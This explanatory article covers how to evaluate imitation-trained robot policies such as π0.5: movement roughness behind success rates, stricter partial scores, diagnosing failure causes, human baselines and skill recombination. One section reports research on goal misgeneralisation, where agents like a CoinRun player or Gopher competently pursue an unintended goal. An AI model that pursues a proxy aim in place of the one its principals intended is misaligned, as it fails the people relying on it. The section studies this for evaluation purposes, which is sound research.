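Success rates usually don't reflect how a robot completed the task. In one episode that Higham and colleagues describe, π0.5 dropped a bowl, picked it up again and put it on the plate, which LIBERO scores as an ordinary success. To measure such differences, they compared successful episodes before and after each change. One measure was jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Abrupt movements produce high jerk, which can wear out a robot's parts.

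With new camera angles on the Spatial suite, two models had nearly equal success rates but moved very differently. The changes in the table are medians across the ten tasks:

| | π0.5 | VLANeXt |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 69.7% | 68.0% |
| Change in duration | +22.5% | +4.2% |
| Change in average jerk of the hand | +24.1% | +3.2% |
| Change in total gripper movement | +37.8% | +2.5% |

A robot's movement can get worse even when its success rate does not fall. On the suite of longer tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 96.9% of episodes with new backgrounds, compared with 94.6% originally, but the average jerk of its hand rose by 8.2%. Across combinations of model, suite and change, larger drops in success rate tended to go with rougher, slower movement. The correlations were moderate (0.40 to 0.56), so the success rate reflects only part of the deterioration.

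The extra movement is less clear as evidence about competence. The gripper may open and close more because the robot is repeatedly trying to grasp, which suggests that the policy is close to failing. But a robot that drops a bowl and retrieves it has also shown that it can recover, an ability that many cloned policies lack.

The measures also leave out failed episodes, so they can miss the worst behaviour. Some changes seemed to make successful movement more consistent. Higham and colleagues suggest this may be because fumbles that the robot recovered from under the original conditions led to failure under the changed ones, so those episodes dropped out of the comparison. All of the tests were in simulation.

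For household robots, a rough success can also mean broken crockery. Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, studied policies on BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of simulated chores. Its standard partial score is the share of sub-goals that hold at the end of an episode. They proposed a stricter version:

$$Q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i, \qquad sQ = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\, p_i\, h_i$$

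Here $g_i$ is 1 if sub-goal $i$ holds at the end and 0 otherwise. $p_i$ falls to 0 if the robot leaves an object such as a kettle tilted too far, and $h_i$ falls to 0 if it mishandles the object on the way. Suppose the robot has to put three appliances in a cabinet and close the door. If it puts them all away but leaves the door open, $Q$ is 0.75. If it also drops one before putting it in, $sQ$ is 0.5.

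Rasouli and colleagues also reran the winning policy from a BEHAVIOR-1K competition with its published settings, and on three tasks its score differed from the published one by more than 27%. They suspect the cause is small random differences in how the simulator renders the scene. A drop of that size between familiar and unfamiliar conditions could therefore come from variation between runs.

### What can cause a failure besides a missing skill?

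A robot that leaves the blue mug on the counter may be unable to handle it, but there are several other possibilities. Each of them suggests a different check:

| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| The robot misread the instruction | Use wording from the demonstrations |
| Its movements were slightly off | Correct the arm's position and see whether the robot finishes |
| The camera or controls were unfamiliar | Restore the old ones but keep the new mug |
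| The task was impossible | Have a person or a scripted program do it with the same arm |
| It lacks the skill | See whether it still fails after all the other checks |

Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, show how common the other causes can be. They ran π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT on 90 simulated tasks that were absent from the models' fine-tuning data. The instructions were new, though some of the scenes were familiar. For each instruction that a model failed at least once, an annotator labelled the main problem:

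| Problem | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood a description such as "the middle bowl" | 47% | 50% |
| Took the wrong object although the instruction named the right one | 25% | 22% |
| Reached the right object but misjudged the distance or force | 23% | 22% |
| Completed the first step and abandoned the second | 5% | 7% |

In the most common failure, the robot took the bowl in the middle of the camera image when the instruction meant the one in the middle of the row on the table. It misinterpreted an ambiguous phrase, which does not show that it cannot pick up bowls.

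The mix of causes of failure depends heavily on the test. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) reports 180 failures in simulated and real trials. Misaligned grasps accounted for 32% of them, badly timed releases for 18%, and failures to follow the instruction for only 10%. Part of the difference from Kwon and colleagues' results is that they deliberately used new instructions and counted each instruction once, however often the robot failed it.

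They also tried correcting the movement directly. After they moved the base of a real robot arm, π0.5 succeeded in only 10 of 30 pick-and-place attempts in each of two conditions with a familiar object. Every failure was a missed grasp. A person watched a failed attempt and wrote a sentence such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds", which software converted into a small adjustment to the robot's actions. With these adjustments, the robot succeeded in all 30 attempts in both conditions. With a new object, success rose from 2 in 30 to 24 in 30. The policy could evidently do the rest of the task and was wrong only about how far to move from its new position. But the person supplied that distance, so 30 out of 30 does not measure what the policy can do alone.

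With or without the corrections, the robot failed every trial of folding a shirt or stacking boxes. Before the move, the same model had scored 92.5% at folding shirts, so the failure shows only that its folding did not work after the change of position, not that it had never learned to fold.

A fixed correction can also do harm. In a simulated microwave task, it rescued 5 of the 9 episodes that would have failed without it but caused 8 of the other 41 to fail.

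### Recording how far the robot got

A robot that never moves and one that drops a mug just short of the shelf both have a success rate of zero. *Spa-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for real robots, therefore records what went wrong in each failed attempt. The robot may never start, choose the wrong object, fail to grasp the right one, drop it early, or reach the goal and fail to let go. Gavenski and colleagues recommend checking which sub-goals an agent reached, to tell whether it was unable to recognise the objects, plan the sequence or carry out the movements.

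Even a precise label for a failure may not identify its cause. Rasouli and colleagues had eight robotics experts sort the failures in 500 videos of chores, and the most common type was a failed grasp. Many of these involved books and other flat objects, which the robot had to slide to the edge of the table before it could grip them. The robot's plan lacked that step, so practice at closing the gripper would not have fixed the problem.

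A robot that always grabs the nearest object will sometimes earn partial credit by accident. Scoring should therefore count a grasp only if the robot picked up the right object, and the layout should vary enough that the nearest object is often the wrong one.

### Fair comparisons with people

Human results help show whether a task is possible and how hard it is. In the Playroom, people succeeded in 65% of positioning trials, so the agent's 37% was much closer to human performance than to a perfect score. Without such a baseline, researchers may compare a machine with an idealised person, a bias that *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation". Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, argue that claims about an algorithm's success require testing people just as rigorously on the same task.

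Comparing machines with people is only informative if both face similar obstacles. Firestone recommends giving machines human limitations, giving people machine limitations, or adapting the task to each. In one of his examples, image classifiers that have to choose from a fixed list of labels make seemingly absurd mistakes, such as labelling meaningless noise as a crossword puzzle. When people had to choose from labels on the same list, they agreed with the classifier more often than chance would predict.

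For the kitchen robot, a matched test would have a person control the same arm under the same time limit, seeing only the robot's camera images. If the person also fails, the camera, the arm or the task may be at fault. If the person succeeds, the equipment is good enough and the problem is probably in the policy. Physical Intelligence's comparison of π0.7 with its own operators partly matched this design, since both folded shirts with the same industrial arms.

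A failure is better evidence of missing competence once researchers have ruled out the other likely causes. Firestone describes a study of nine image networks that learned to judge whether one shape was inside another or touching it, but did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. People find the same-or-different task trivial, and neither eyesight nor the choice of answers could explain the gap. Those networks are old and far simpler than current models, but the reasoning still applies.

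### Skilful behaviour with the wrong aim

A policy can also keep its skill in a new setting but use it to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end, usually passing the coin on the way. It had learned to get through levels, but it behaved more as if its goal were to go right than to get the coin.

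They call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or dies. Their formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$. One treats the agent as pursuing some reward, and the other as a device following a fixed rule. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the agent earns little of the intended reward and, on average,

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) > p_{\text{device}}(\tau)$$

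so that its path is more probable if it is pursuing some other reward.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, show both kinds of failure in one agent. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order, usually by following an expert that knew the order. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with one that always chose a wrong order, it followed skilfully and kept losing points, although it could observe the losses. Its skill at following made it do worse than an agent acting at random would have done.

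These experiments used reinforcement learning, so they are not direct evidence about imitation, but the same ambiguity can arise without rewards. In CoinRun, "go right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward during training. An imitator's demonstrations likewise fit both "reach left" and "reach for the mug" if the mug is always on the left. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves in general that training in a setting that is ambiguous between goals may produce goal misgeneralisation.

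Shah and colleagues also give an example without reinforcement learning. They showed the language model Gopher ten worked examples in which it had to ask for the values of two unknown variables before calculating an answer. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked for the value of 6. Asking at least one question was consistent with every example, but the written instructions told it to answer once it knew all the values.

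Imitation-trained robots show similar behaviour. In Chen and colleagues' swap test, π0.5 skilfully tracked the wrong object. Rasouli and colleagues report a robot that carried a shoe to the kitchen and put it in the fridge. But Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the model is capable of the intended task in the new setting, for instance because it could learn the task with a little further training. Neither robot result shows that the model had this capability. A tendency to repeat familiar motions could also explain both results, without assuming that the policy has any aim.

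Varied training helps in both cases. Placing the coin at random in 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced the problem, and varying the layout of the demonstrations helped π0.5 find objects in new positions.

It is harder to predict which aim an agent will learn from ambiguous training. Langosco and colleagues trained one agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it was choosing by colour rather than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach particular objects in mazes, then offered them pairs of objects, many of them new. Shape usually affected these agents' choices more than colour did. The choices were consistent enough that a single score for each object predicted, in about 90% of held-out pairs, which one the agent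 would choose more often. Agents trained on one object and then another still favoured features of the first, so earlier stages of training can affect behaviour that the last stage never tested.

### Is recombination enough?

Even if passing a test is good evidence that an agent can recombine skills, people disagree about how much that ability is worth. Ai and colleagues, who developed π0.7, regard compositional generalisation as essentially the remixing of known skills. This view has a lot in its favour. Most new sentences consist of old words, and a household robot that could combine ten movements with every object and place in the kitchen would be useful even if it never invented a new movement.

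In *Beyond Mimicry*, Gavenski and colleagues call current imitation-trained agents "sophisticated memorisation machines" and argue that the field has pursued the wrong objective. They say agents learn to reproduce demonstrations faithfully, from as few examples as possible, because researchers reward them for it. Gavenski and colleagues want researchers to define success as adaptability instead.

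*Beyond Mimicry* defines adaptability as learning basic movements once and recombining them in new contexts. Ai and colleagues share this aim, so the dispute is over whether current agents achieve it. *Beyond Mimicry* is a research proposal without experiments, and the evidence from elsewhere varies with the type of recombination. "Memorisation machines" is too harsh a description of π0.5 when it pairs familiar objects with new destinations on MESA, but a fairly good one when it has to put away two objects after learning with one.

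Whether recombination is enough also depends on what counts as a part. If the parts are tiny hand movements, every action a robot could take is a recombination, including scooping rice for the first time. Even a retrieval policy recombines in this sense. The claim that recombination is enough becomes testable if researchers list the parts before the test, such as grasping, placing and opening. A new sequence of these parts would then be evidence of recombination, while scooping would need another explanation.

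The ability to combine parts may also come from outside the imitation-trained policy. Gavenski and colleagues propose that agents learn movements by imitation while a planner or a general language model arranges them. π0.7 was used in a similar way when a person, and later a trained model, gave it step-by-step instructions for using the air fryer. Success in such a setup shows what the whole system can do, and researchers would have to test the movements and the planning separately to find out which one limits the system.

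Better recombination would create a new problem, because an agent can combine safe behaviours into an unsafe one. For example, a robot might learn from harmless demonstrations to carry a full kettle and to hand objects to a child, and then hand the child the kettle. Gavenski and colleagues therefore argue that safety rules have to cover combinations of movements, including those nobody has demonstrated.
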